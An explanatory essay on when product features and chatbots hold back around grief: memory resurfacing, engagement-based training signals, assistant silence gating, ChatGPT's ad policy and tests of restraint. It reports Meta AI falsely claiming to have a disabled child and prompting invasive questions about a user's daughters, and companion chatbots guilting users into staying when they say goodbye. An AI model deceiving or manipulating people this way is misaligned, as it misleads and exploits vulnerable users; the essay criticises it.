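Instead of switching a feature off, a company can delay it, show it only on request, or show it without decoration. Each option has its own benefits and harms, so a milder version may be suitable where the full feature is too risky.

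Switching a feature off is best when the feature itself is the problem, as with the poll. The ban can be limited to a single article or photo, though Microsoft's broader ban was a sensible precaution while the company did not know what had gone wrong.

Delay works when the context is likely to change. Facebook could bring its balloons back to Indonesia once people had stopped using "selamat" to ask about survivors. LookOut waited longer to act after someone opened a long email because people wanted time to read it first. A system can hold back an old holiday photo for a few months with little loss, but a memory tied to an anniversary loses much of its meaning a week later. Someone also has to decide when the delay should end, and a fixed period will be too short for some mourners and too long for others.

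Showing something only on request gives people the most control over timing. In one of its modes, LookOut waited for the user to click its icon before acting, though it could put a small red check mark on the icon when it had a suggestion. A photo app could similarly show a plain link to sensitive memories in place of a slideshow. A detector's false alarms would then do less harm, because a wrongly flagged photo would still be one tap away.

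The weakness of showing a memory only on request is that few people may tap the link. Nextdoor's first trial included a switch for showing all comments, and people used it in under 1% of the cases where it appeared. They may not have wanted to read offensive comments, or may not have noticed the switch. A bereaved person has much more reason to look for a photo of someone they loved. But if the link is as hard to find as Facebook's settings for Memories, showing a memory on request will have much the same effect as switching it off.

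Showing something without decoration means keeping the picture but removing the music, confetti or cheerful caption. This is easier than rewriting part of a post, which *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* proposes, because the company added the decoration and can leave it out without changing anything the user made. It can even leave it out for everyone, with no need for a detector. Without decoration, there would have been no dancing partygoers around Rebecca Meyer's face, but the photo would still have appeared in her father's feed on Christmas Eve without his asking for it.

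## What training signals can teach restraint?

A system learns when to keep a feature off from examples labeled to show that the feature should have stayed off, or was right to. Engagement signals contain very few such examples. Companies can also collect dismissals, survey answers and labels from raters, but each misses something that matters to a grieving person. A harder problem to fix is that most of these signals rely on people reacting to a feature, and one that stays off gives them nothing to react to.

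Nearly all the research on these signals concerns video feeds, political posts and AI assistants, so applying it to grief means reasoning by analogy.

### Dismissals, hides and reports

People rarely give negative feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Only about 29% of sampled users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Of those users, 60% flagged at most one in 1,000 videos they saw, and over 95% flagged at most one in 100.

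Watch time cannot make up for the missing flags, because people watched flagged and unflagged videos for similar proportions of their length. A missing flag is also weak evidence that a user had no objection to a video. About 9% of these users let a video pass the first time and flagged it when it came up again. They watched it for an average of half a second the first time and almost 11 seconds the second, so many had probably skipped it at first.

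*CoNRec* (2026), which presents a model of what users dislike, warns against treating every ignored post as a disliked one. Doing so would provide plenty of examples, but a user who doesn't react positively is usually neutral. For the same reason, a company can't predict harm by reversing the rankings of a model that predicts likes.

A flag also doesn't show why someone used it. A mourner who hides a photo may find it painful or dull, or may welcome it on another day. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their feeds, "Not interested" was the most common form of explicit feedback. Participants blocked or reported only when they had a strong negative reaction, for example to offensive content. A picture of someone's late mother isn't offensive and breaks no rule, so blocking and reporting don't suit it. Most of the people Lustig and colleagues interviewed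 just scrolled past.

De Toni and colleagues found a way to use flags even when they are sparse. Their method raises the score an item needs to be recommended until the expected share of flagged items falls below a chosen limit. It then fills the gaps with videos the person has already watched and not flagged. This is a sensible way to replace a bad video, but it would work poorly for family photos, because a picture that a father enjoyed last year would count as safe even if his daughter has since died.

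### Surveys

Meta's Reels survey asks people directly how well videos match their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Meta can then use thousands of answers a day to estimate how people would respond to all the other videos. The new model identified 66.1% of the videos that matched people's interests, compared with 45.4% for Meta's older rules.

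Meta gives some survey answers more weight than others to correct for people who don't reply. This works if those who reply are otherwise similar to those who don't. But someone who closes the app because a picture upset her will not answer the survey, and Meta may have no data to distinguish her from a user who was just busy.

The wording of survey questions also matters. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) describes an internal Facebook study that found no effect of large ranking changes on general well-being and recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. For a resurfacing feature, a suitable question might be "Did we show you anything this week that you wish we hadn't?" Someone could answer yes and still be satisfied with the app as a whole.

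Some surveys serve much the same purpose as engagement signals. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey measure, developed at Meta, of whether people intend to return to the platform. A mourner may intend to return because her friends are there, even if the last photo she saw there hurt her.

### Predicted negative feedback

Few people press buttons such as "not interested," so a company can predict who would press them. X does this and subtracts points for a predicted tap. According to Social Media Today, the August 2026 weights were −43 for a predicted "not interested" tap and −31 for a predicted block. Blocking someone is a much more serious step, so the weights don't measure how upset people are.

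A model trained on a few people's feedback can predict how everyone else would respond, including people who have never hidden a post. But gaps in the feedback also affect the predictions. If mourners scroll past painful photos without pressing anything, the model will predict that mourners seldom object.

Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists an estimate of how likely someone would be to click "Interested" if the choice appeared below a video. Instagram may never show the person that choice, but estimating the answer is better than counting a missing answer as approval. The inputs include the posts the person has reshared and how often other viewers visited the author's profile, neither of which is likely to reveal a death.

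### Labels from raters and from the people affected

Before a feature launches and can hurt users, a company can also pay trained raters to mark situations where it should stay off. For example, a few thousand news articles marked "no poll" would give a poll generator the examples of restraint that its training data lacks. Most raters would agree that an article about a killing should not have a poll.

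Raters are much less reliable at judging what another person feels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared labels from human raters and language models with the emotions writers reported, and found a substantial mismatch. Human raters did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Bereaved raters might therefore judge bereavement better than others, although the study did not test this. They would still make mistakes, because mourners disagree even about whether they want to see a photo on an anniversary.

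The people affected know best what they want. However, there are few of them, labeling painful pictures is distressing, and those willing to do it may cope better than those who refuse. It makes sense to have raters decide which articles should never have a poll, and to ask bereaved people only about what no rater could know, such as whether a woman wants to see photos of her brother this month.

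### Facebook's changes to political ranking

The best-documented case of a company changing its signals for sensitive subjects concerns politics, where comments and shares had also proved misleading. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that a BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti blamed a change Facebook had made to encourage interaction between friends and family.

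In February 2021 Facebook began to show less political content to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. That August, in some tests, it gave less weight to the predicted chance that someone would comment on or share a political post. It also gave more weight to predicted negative feedback on posts about politics and current events. In May 2022 Stepanov and Gupta reported in *Political Content in Feeds*, Facebook's running account of the tests, that surveyed users "saw less of the content they did not find valuable." In July 2022 Facebook applied the lower weight on comments and shares to political posts worldwide.

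Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is* quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, which found that Facebook had gone further and removed all the weight it gave to predicted comments and shares on civic topics. In late 2021, Mark Zuckerberg and the board had also told staff to demote "sensitive" subjects as much as possible.

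The demotion had considerable side effects. Views fell more for established news outlets than for outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. According to an internal presentation, most users wanted to see as much civic content as before, or more, and objected mainly to the divisiveness and misinformation in it. According to The Washington Times (2023), an internal analysis found that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost," and by the summer of 2022 the company had chosen a more gradual approach.

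These findings are compatible with what the surveyed users said. If a company shows people less political content of every kind, they will see less of what they dislike and also less of what they value. In the terms used for memories and polls, Facebook published a survey result that reflected a fall in false firings, but it didn't report what happened to wrongful suppressions.

There is better evidence that dropping engagement signals reduces harm. Iyer, who worked at Facebook for more than four years, and Schroeder write that the company found fewer bad experiences, including fewer bullying reports and fewer views of violent or graphic content, after it removed some of these incentives. They mention that Facebook made a similar change for health content and stopped using predicted popularity to rank it.

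A rule for one topic works only where software can recognize the topic. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, proposed extending one such rule from civic and health posts to all posts. The rule removed a prediction of the interaction that would follow if someone shared a post. The staff explained that the civic classifier "does not have high coverage in many At-Risk countries," meaning countries where Facebook saw a risk of violence.

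The note described a plan for a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users divided among three changes and 1% as a control group. One of the other two changes slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the other demoted posts that had passed through two or more reshares. None of the three required software to interpret a post's content. Facebook's staff reported that these kinds of methods caught the largest share of content that could lead to violence in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

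A rule that ignored comments and shares on posts about death would have the same weakness. Applying the change to every post avoids this problem but also affects posts about holidays and weddings.

Meta has since reversed much of its approach. *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, states that the company will treat political content more like other content and may recommend it from accounts people don't follow. Users can adjust how much they see. The policy doesn't specify whether predicted comments and shares have regained their old weight for political posts. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* described the algorithm changes Meta announced in January 2025 as the least clear and probably the most important part of its new policy.

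All of this evidence concerns contested topics, and the analogy with tragedy is imperfect. People often argue in the comments under a political post, but under a death announcement they mostly offer condolences. If the main feed ignored those condolences, friends might miss the news, so the change suits a festive album or a slideshow much better.

### Training an assistant to stay silent

Changing ranking weights only reorders a feed. Developers of AI assistants that offer unprompted help have gone further by training the model to stay silent in some cases.

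The idea of deciding separately whether to offer suggestions at all is at least ten years old. *Smart Reply* (2016) describes a Google feature that suggested short answers to emails. Before the feature generated any answers, a small neural network estimated whether suggestions would be useful, and the process stopped if the score was too low. The network let through about 11% of messages. One of its purposes was to exclude emails on sensitive topics.

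The training labels did not match that purpose, because they recorded only whether someone had used a mobile device to reply to a message. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), describes the estimate as the chance that the user would type a short reply. People often answer news of a death from their phones, with a few words such as "I'm so sorry." By these labels, an email about a death would be a good candidate for suggestions.

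Google found that it could help for Smart Reply to offer suggestions slightly too often, since an unused suggestion does the user little harm. That is true of routine email, but not of an email about a death. Smart Reply had the right structure for restraint, because a gate decided whether to suggest replies before the generator ran, but it learned from an engagement signal.

#### PASK's silent marker

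Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, present an assistant that follows meetings, lessons and everyday conversations. After each new piece of text, its model produces one of three markers, which mean stay silent, give quick help, or give fuller help using what the system remembers about the user. The stated goal is to maximize the expected value of

Σ γᵗ(Rₜ − λCₜ)

where R is the benefit of the help at turn t and C is the cost of an unnecessary or badly timed interruption. The weight λ sets how much interruptions matter, much like the ratio of harm to benefit in Horvitz's analysis, and γ makes later turns count for less.

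Training approximated this goal in two stages. The model first learned from 100,000 synthetic examples that included the correct marker. It then practiced on 2,000 real sessions whose labels had been corrected by participants or others who knew the subject. An automatic rule rewarded the model for intervening at the right time. A language model also scored its help from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the person's need and whether it was plausible and necessary.

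The researchers tested the model on 100 other sessions with 3,936 turns, about 42% of which called for help:

| Model | Correct when help was needed | Correct when silence was needed |
|---|---|---|
| PASK's model before training | 28.8% | 88.9% |
| PASK's model after training | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% |

Training made the model far more helpful but slightly worse at staying silent. That tradeoff is good for a meeting assistant, and the main score weighted helpfulness and silence equally. It would be a bad tradeoff for a feature whose mistakes hurt people much more than its successes please them. Teaching restraint therefore requires both including silence among the model's possible outputs and penalizing wrong interruptions heavily enough.

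#### One model for the gate and the hint

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied an assistant that offers hints of one to three words during a conversation, such as a name the user is trying to remember. At each pause, it decides whether to offer a hint. In one version, a single small model makes this decision partway through its computation and continues, to write the hint, only if it has decided to give one. Talukder and Haque trained the model on both tasks together, using labels that marked which pauses needed a hint and what the hint should be.

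The test had 28,058 pauses, about 12% of which needed a hint. The combined model gave a hint at 2.9% of the pauses where it should have stayed silent, compared with 3.5% for a separate gate. Because pauses that called for silence were more than seven times as common as the others, even a 3.5% error rate meant that 23.5% of the separate gate's 3,682 hints were unneeded.

A separate language model generated the conversations and selected the moments for hints, so the assistant learned from that model's estimates of when a hint would help. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate did only about as well as a simple method based on observable metadata.

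#### Forecasting the result of holding back

In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for shops that watches a customer on video and chooses among five actions: greet, ask a question, inform, recommend, or hold back. It first describes the customer's behavior and likely intentions. It then forecasts the outcome of each action, including holding back, with the likely benefits and risks, and compares the forecasts.

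The training data was mostly synthetic and included 2,001 examples of an action and its expected result. The researchers tested the assistant on 509 held-out cases:

| Forecasts available when choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| The four active choices only | 47.9% |
| All five, including holding back | 63.7% |

In all three conditions, the assistant could choose to hold back. Forecasting only the active choices barely helped, and almost all the improvement depended on adding a forecast for holding back. This suggests that a system should not always assume that doing nothing has zero effect. If the system holds back, a widow might have a quiet morning, or she might miss a picture she had hoped to see.

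The score covers all five actions, so it doesn't show how many of the extra correct answers were decisions to hold back. Two older general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher, at 69.0% and 69.7%. More importantly, the "results" in the training data were predictions based on expert judgment and written rules, not records of what real customers did after being left alone.

### Silence produces no feedback

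When a feature shows an item, the user can click on it, dismiss it or complain. When the feature stays off, the user usually doesn't know that anything could have appeared, so the company never learns whether keeping it off was right. This missing-feedback problem affects surveys as well as clicks, because Meta can ask people only about videos it has shown them.

The company can see only the errors in which its gate lets a painful photo through, because people complain about those and can't react to photos they were never shown. Suppose the gate holds back 100,000 photos because someone in them has probably died, and the people concerned would have welcomed 70,000 of them. The company's records would show none of those 70,000 errors. Each round of retraining could therefore make the gate stricter, and nothing in the data would make it more lenient.

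*CoNRec* points out that current systems typically remove a disliked item for good, so the user never gets another chance to react to it. Someone who dismisses a picture of her husband a month after his funeral may want to see it two years later, but the software will still be hiding it because of her first response.

Companies usually solve this in other products by showing a small random sample of the withheld items and recording what happens. If the company showed 1,000 of the 100,000 photos, it could estimate to within about three percentage points the share that people welcomed. But it would knowingly show about 300 people a picture that hurt them. With a sample of 100, it would hurt about 30 people and know the share only to within about nine points.

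Such a test is hard to justify when the company could ask for volunteers. It would deliberately show mourners photos that the software expects to hurt them, without their consent and mostly for other people's benefit. The test would still do some good, because about 700 people would see a picture they were glad to have, and without any test the gate might keep hiding such pictures indefinitely. There is no reason to test a poll about a killing, because nobody loses anything if it stays off.

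Companies can recover some of the missing feedback in less harmful ways, such as asking later. Several months after a photo app starts holding back pictures of someone, the company could tell the user and ask whether they would like to see them. A yes would be good evidence that the pictures are welcome now, but it wouldn't show that they would have been welcome earlier. The question would also reveal that the software had inferred a death, so it best suits people who have asked for a pause themselves.

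An app can also get a training signal by letting people opt in. If it keeps sensitive memories in a separate place, it can learn from who opens that place, when, and what they look at, and nobody comes across a painful picture unexpectedly. But the people who go there want to look, so their reactions would make the pictures seem more welcome than they are to mourners in general. Someone who never goes there may not want to see the pictures, or may not have noticed the link.

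A company can also learn from comparable cases in which its detector missed a death and a bereaved person saw memories that the gate would otherwise have held back. No detector finds every death, so these cases will occur without the company exposing anyone on purpose. But the detector does not miss people at random. Those it misses may, for example, have posted less about their loss, and people who grieve privately may want different things from those who announce a death to everyone they know.

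### When to ask

How someone labels a photo can also depend on when they are asked. Jeremy, the father who cried over a photo of his own father, found the experience beautiful. He might have reported only distress if asked a few seconds after seeing the photo, but the next day he would probably have said he was glad to have seen it. Experiments on reminiscing, none specifically about grief, have found both an immediate drop in mood and later gains in well-being.

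A company that used only immediate answers would therefore hide some pictures that people come to value. If it used only later answers, it would count a miserable morning as harmless as long as the person had recovered by the weekend.

It would be better to ask twice and keep both answers with their dates instead of averaging them. The first answer can help decide whether a picture should appear without warning, and the second whether it should remain easy to find. A company should also track people who answer the first time and then stop using the feature, since later answers come only from those who stayed. The widow who deleted her Facebook account to escape the reminders would have counted in a later survey only as someone who did not reply.

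## What should a chatbot switch off when someone is grieving?

When someone tells a chatbot about a death, the chatbot should still answer. Eric Meyer hadn't asked for what Facebook showed him on Christmas Eve, so Facebook could have shown him nothing. But a woman who types "My father died this morning and I don't know what to do first" has asked for help, and a refusal would let her down. The company should therefore mainly switch off what it adds to the answer, such as ads, suggested questions and messages that encourage her to keep chatting.

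### The answer and its additions

Suppose the answer offers brief condolences and explains whom to call. These invented examples show what a chatbot might add, and what it should do instead:

| Addition | Example | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ad | A card for a law firm that handles estates | Leave it out |
| Suggested questions | A button reading "How much does a funeral cost?" | Leave them out unless she asks what else to consider |
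| Follow-up hook | "Want to know the mistake most families make?" | Leave it out |
| Cheerful formatting | Emoji and exclamation marks | Write plain sentences |
| Urging her to stay or return | "Don't go yet, I'm still here for you!" | Leave it out |

Some additions are worth keeping. The chatbot might ask whether her father died at home or in a hospital, because the answer affects whom she should call. If she seems to be in danger herself, it should tell her how to get help, even though she didn't ask. It is useful to check whether the chatbot would still include the addition if the company didn't care how long she stayed. The hook about the mistake fails this test, because the chatbot could have told her what the mistake was.

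Ads are probably the easiest addition to remove. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI designed ChatGPT's ad selection to run separately from the system that writes replies, so a delay or outage in the ad service doesn't hold up an answer. A gate can therefore block the ad and leave the answer unchanged. Hooks and emoji are harder to remove because the model writes them as part of its reply. The developer has to train or instruct the model to leave them out, or have a second program edit the text.

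### OpenAI's rule on ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. A labeled ad may appear below an answer. OpenAI's software chooses it by matching ads to the conversation and, if the user allows personalization, to past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers also bid for the space. They can pay for views or clicks and aim a campaign at conversions, such as sales.

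People tell chatbots things they would not type into a shop's search box, which makes badly chosen ads more hurtful. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical chatbot that used intimate disclosures to choose ads. They worried that someone who admitted to a gambling problem might see casino promotions. They also saw a conflict of interest in a system that both offers support and sells advertising. OpenAI's ban on gambling ads addresses their example but not the conflict of interest.

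At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." It was unclear whether this covered bereavement, since grief is not in itself an illness and a question about a funeral is not obviously about health. When OpenAI announced its plans in January, a University of Sydney commentary (2026) had complained that it offered little clarity about what counted as "sensitive" or who would decide.

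OpenAI has since revised its policies several times. These are the changes that matter most to bereaved users:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Sensitive conversations remain off limits. |
| After April 29 | OpenAI adds "personal health conversations" to its list of sensitive contexts. |
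| August | OpenAI permits ads for legal services in the United States. |
| November | OpenAI publishes a more detailed list of contexts without ads, which includes grief. |

Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports the second change, based on a comparison of the policy with an archived copy. OpenAI has also narrowed its wording for users. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now promises no ads near "personal health, mental health, or politics," while the original promise covered "health" in general.

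OpenAI now bars ads, at least on paper, from conversations that show a real person's emotional vulnerability, "such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress" (*Ad policies*, updated November 20). The same page also bars ads from conversations centered on disasters or mass-casualty incidents, but gives a different reason, that advertisers don't want their brands there.

OpenAI described the November update as a clarification of existing policy, so it may already have been keeping ads out of conversations about grief. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), which summarized the August version of the policy, mentioned mental and personal health but not grief.

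### Where the rule is unclear

OpenAI's software considers whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference "does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible." That leaves room for doubt in many conversations that follow a death. Consider three invented messages:

- "I can't stop crying since my brother died."
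- "I need sandwiches for 40 people after my mother's funeral on Friday."
- "How do I transfer a car when the owner has died?"

The first message clearly rules out ads. The second is a request about catering for a funeral, so the software might allow an ad for a caterer. Some mourners would find that ad useful, but others would feel that a company was making money from their mother's death. The third is a legal question with no sign of emotion. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads near legal advice by default, and lawyers in the United States have been able to advertise since August, so an ad for an estate lawyer seems possible.

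Bereaved people have to ask many questions like the third, about wills, bank accounts and insurance, so the April change affects them even though OpenAI presented it as a change for regulated advice. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew that the company would show ads near such subjects only in limited circumstances. Her examples were general questions about exercise or diet, and budgeting tools offered in response to broad financial questions. A question about a dead relative's car is more personal than these, and it's unclear from the policy how the software would treat it.

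A stricter rule would be to show no ads in any conversation that mentions the death of someone the user knew. This would cost OpenAI very little. The company reported advertising revenue running at $1 billion a year at the end of August, and in October it reported that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, which works out to about 83 cents per weekly user per year. Many of those people never see ads, but even if only one in ten did, OpenAI would earn about $8.30 a year from each person who saw them, so showing a typical mourner no ads for a month would cost it about 70 cents.

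The rule also wouldn't discourage discussion of deaths the way it might discourage a news site from covering them, because a chatbot company doesn't decide what its users ask about. False alarms would do little harm, since a user whose question about a novel was mistaken for a real bereavement would just not see an ad.

#### Ads in later conversations

Even if a chatbot shows no ads during a conversation about a death, that conversation may still influence the ads it shows later. If personalization is on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad. A man could plan his wife's funeral on Monday and ask for a soup recipe on Tuesday. Nothing in the recipe chat would give a reason to withhold ads, but if ChatGPT drew on Monday's chat, he might see an ad for sympathy flowers under the recipe.

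OpenAI promises not to give advertisers anyone's chats or sensitive information, but its help page does not specify whether the software ignores conversations about a death when choosing later ads. The software should ignore them unless the user asks otherwise.

#### Ads beside images

OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT creates an image and disappear when the image is ready. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising. These could work well if a user says she wants a picture for her mother's memorial service. But if she uploads an old family photo and asks ChatGPT only to remove a scratch, her request and the photo might not show that anyone in it has died. Facebook's software had the same problem with the photo of Meyer's daughter.

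ChatGPT users can avoid ads without explaining why. ChatGPT shows none in Temporary Chats, which don't use or update its memory of the user, and none on its more expensive plans. Free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. These options help mourners who know about them. Almost none of the people interviewed about Facebook's memory settings knew the settings existed, so OpenAI shouldn't rely on mourners to find these options themselves.

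### Does ChatGPT keep to the rule?

The two large studies of ChatGPT's ads were not designed to answer this question. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports on 50,006 commercial prompts that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, ran in the United States on July 23. Ads appeared on 28.69% of the prompts that SE Ranking had classed as healthcare, but these were all commercial queries. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, the rule protects personal health conversations, and the data can't show whether ads appeared in those.

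SE Ranking's results on relevance are more useful. About 14% of the ads were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one. Someone looking for a newspaper subscription saw an ad for an electricity company. For prompts about relationships, the figure was 51%. Software that misjudges what a shopper wants may also misjudge what a mourner wants. But OpenAI decides separately whether to show an ad at all, and that step could be much more accurate.

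An academic audit by Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to find out who sees ads in ChatGPT. They collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Each extra $1,000 in an account's simulated household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of receiving an ad, which compounds to about 18% lower odds for an extra $10,000. The audit could not explain the pattern. But if it holds for real users, and if OpenAI's safeguards sometimes fail, poorer mourners would see more of the misplaced ads, and they are also less able to pay for a plan without ads.

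Seeing no ads in a few test chats about grief would prove little, because the audit found fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. If ads were equally rare in conversations about grief and OpenAI had no rule against showing them there, someone who tried 100 of those conversations would still have about a 6% chance of seeing no ads.

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results are reassuring about ads in general, but they are weak evidence about how ads affect the small share of users who are grieving.

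Outside companies are starting to check where the ads appear, but they do so for advertisers. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a trial with IAS, an ad measurement company, for a selected group of advertisers. A brand that wants to avoid distressing subjects will often want the same thing as a mourner who wants to be left alone. But a funeral director might be happy to appear beside a message about a mother's funeral, and a brand-safety report could reasonably count that as a good match.

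### Meta AI's uninvited contributions

Ads at least stay separate from the chatbot's answer. In two cases involving Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook and Instagram, the chatbot wrote the uninvited text itself. Neither case involved a death, but both show what can happen when a feature runs without a check on whether it should.

In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group asked about other people's experiences with New York City schools for children who are both gifted and disabled ("2e", or twice exceptional). Meta AI answered "I have a child who is also 2e," and praised a particular school, according to 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*. The reply was the top-ranked comment. The chatbot later apologized and wrote that it had no personal experiences or children.

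Casey Fiesler, a researcher who studies online communities, wrote in Discover Magazine that Meta AI posted such replies when someone tagged it, or when someone asked a question in a post and nobody responded within an hour. Group administrators could turn the feature off.

An hour without an answer is a poor reason for a chatbot to step in. A practical question may have gone unnoticed, or people may just be asleep. In a bereavement group, a father might ask whether anyone else still keeps their child's room as it was. He wants to hear from another parent, even if the reply comes the next day. Meta could have required the chatbot to also check whether a question asked for information or for someone's experience. The New York parent's post would have failed that check because it explicitly asked for experience.

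Fiesler explained the false claim about a child by pointing out that a model trained on millions of posts and comments tends to answer a support-group question as people do, with personal experience and sympathy. She has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of diabetic children ask for help. She thought a chatbot claiming to have raised such a child would be "borderline cruel." For the same reason, a chatbot in a bereavement group could write that it had lost a son too.

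The second case began in September 2026, when Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in a car. She did not name the girl. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Meta AI added the suggested question "Who's the child passenger?" to the video on Facebook.

Robins clicked on it to see what would happen. The answer named both her daughters, apparently based on posts relatives had shared over several years. Meta AI then suggested more questions, including one about the girls' ages.

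This was mainly a privacy failure, but the suggestion also resembles Microsoft's poll. In both cases, the software found something a post or article had left open and encouraged people to be curious about it. Death announcements often leave out the cause, sometimes because the family doesn't want to discuss it. A feature that looks for missing facts could easily suggest "How did he die?" beneath the announcement, and the answer might draw on something an aunt had posted.

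Robins kept clicking because she was alarmed, but a system trained on clicks would record her clicking as interest. Meta would do better to decide whether a post should have suggested questions before its software writes any. Posts about a death and posts that show someone's children should have none.

### Messages that urge people to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or partner. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these chatbots do when someone tries to leave a conversation. A language model played the user. After the chatbot had replied four times, the researchers sent it an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 1,200 responses to these goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai.

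Two people then read the responses and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some chatbots made users feel they were leaving too soon, and some implied that they would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye and kept talking.

The conversations were short and simulated, and the apps were companion apps, so the results may not carry over to a general assistant. None of the tests involved grief. But the tactics would be particularly unkind to someone whose husband has just died, because they rely on making her feel guilty about leaving someone. They can also look successful to the company, because a reply like "Sorry, I really do have to sleep" counts as another message.

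A goodbye clearly signals that the user wants to stop, so this is a good place for an absolute rule. The chatbot should say goodbye briefly, without a question or a teaser. It could mention once that the conversation will still be there, which may comfort someone who can't sleep. It should not send a notification the next day asking how the user is, unless the user has asked for one. Owners who had lost a pet told Shi and DiFranzo that they didn't want a memorial app that demanded their attention, and a chatbot that checks in every evening could become the same kind of burden.

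OpenAI's advertising principles include the statement "We don't optimize for time spent." This is sensible, but it doesn't rule out every way of keeping people engaged. A company could ignore time spent and still reward a model for how often people come back, or for ratings from users who enjoy being asked to stay. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which protects dependent users from advertisers but doesn't change how the chatbot talks to them.

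### Could holding back also hurt?

The main objection is that a chatbot can be too restrained. Someone who writes about her dead husband at three in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to. If the chatbot responds curtly to her grief, or gives her a phone number and ends the conversation, she may feel rejected.

This is a strong objection to withholding the answer but a weak one to removing ads or suggested questions, because nobody is likely to feel abandoned when those are missing. Warmth is different because it is part of what many people want from the reply. If a company turned it off as one more engagement feature, that would be a wrongful suppression, and more painful than hiding a photo, because the user has just asked for a response.

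The experiments on revisiting memories are only indirect evidence about ending a conversation, because their results were mixed and the participants were not writing to a chatbot. They don't justify a company cutting a mourner off or encouraging her to continue when she wants to stop.

More warmth isn't always kinder either. Fiesler mentions a study in which some patients who used a chatbot before a medical consultation found its expressions of empathy insincere or offensive. That was a medical setting, but some mourners would probably react the same way. A chatbot could reduce this risk by limiting its sympathy to what it can honestly say. "I'm sorry about your father" is fine. "I know how you feel" is not true, and "I lost my dad too" repeats the mistake Meta AI made in the parents' group.

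A sudden change of manner could also hurt. If someone has joked with a chatbot for months and now jokes about her late father's terrible taste in hats, a solemn reply would be out of place. The chatbot should follow her tone, which is easier than deciding in advance how a mourner ought to sound. Grieving people also need rest from grief, so if she next asks about a pasta recipe, the chatbot should help with the recipe and not bring up the funeral. The ads can stay off for the rest of the conversation, because she is still grieving.

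## How can restraint be tested?

A test of restraint has to count two kinds of mistake separately. The false firing rate is how often the feature fires in sensitive cases, and the wrongful suppression rate is how often it stays off when the user would have wanted it. A company can eliminate false firings by keeping the feature off all the time, or wrongful suppressions by letting it fire every time, so neither rate means much alone.

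Researchers have recently built careful tests of when an AI should speak up in a group conversation. There seems to be no similar test for conversations about grief, but someone could use their methods as a model for building one.

### Why accuracy and engagement hide both errors

Suppose a memory feature has 100,000 chances to fire, 100 of them sensitive. To keep the example simple, assume that users want the feature in every ordinary case and in none of the sensitive ones. The middle row uses the hypothetical detector from the earlier base-rate example:

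| Design | False firing rate | Wrongful suppression rate | Accuracy | Times it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fires | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| Stays off when the detector flags an item | 5% | 2% | 98.0% | 97,907 |
| Never fires | 0% | 100% | 0.1% | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The design that always turns the feature on has the best accuracy and probably the most clicks, but it hurts all 100 people.

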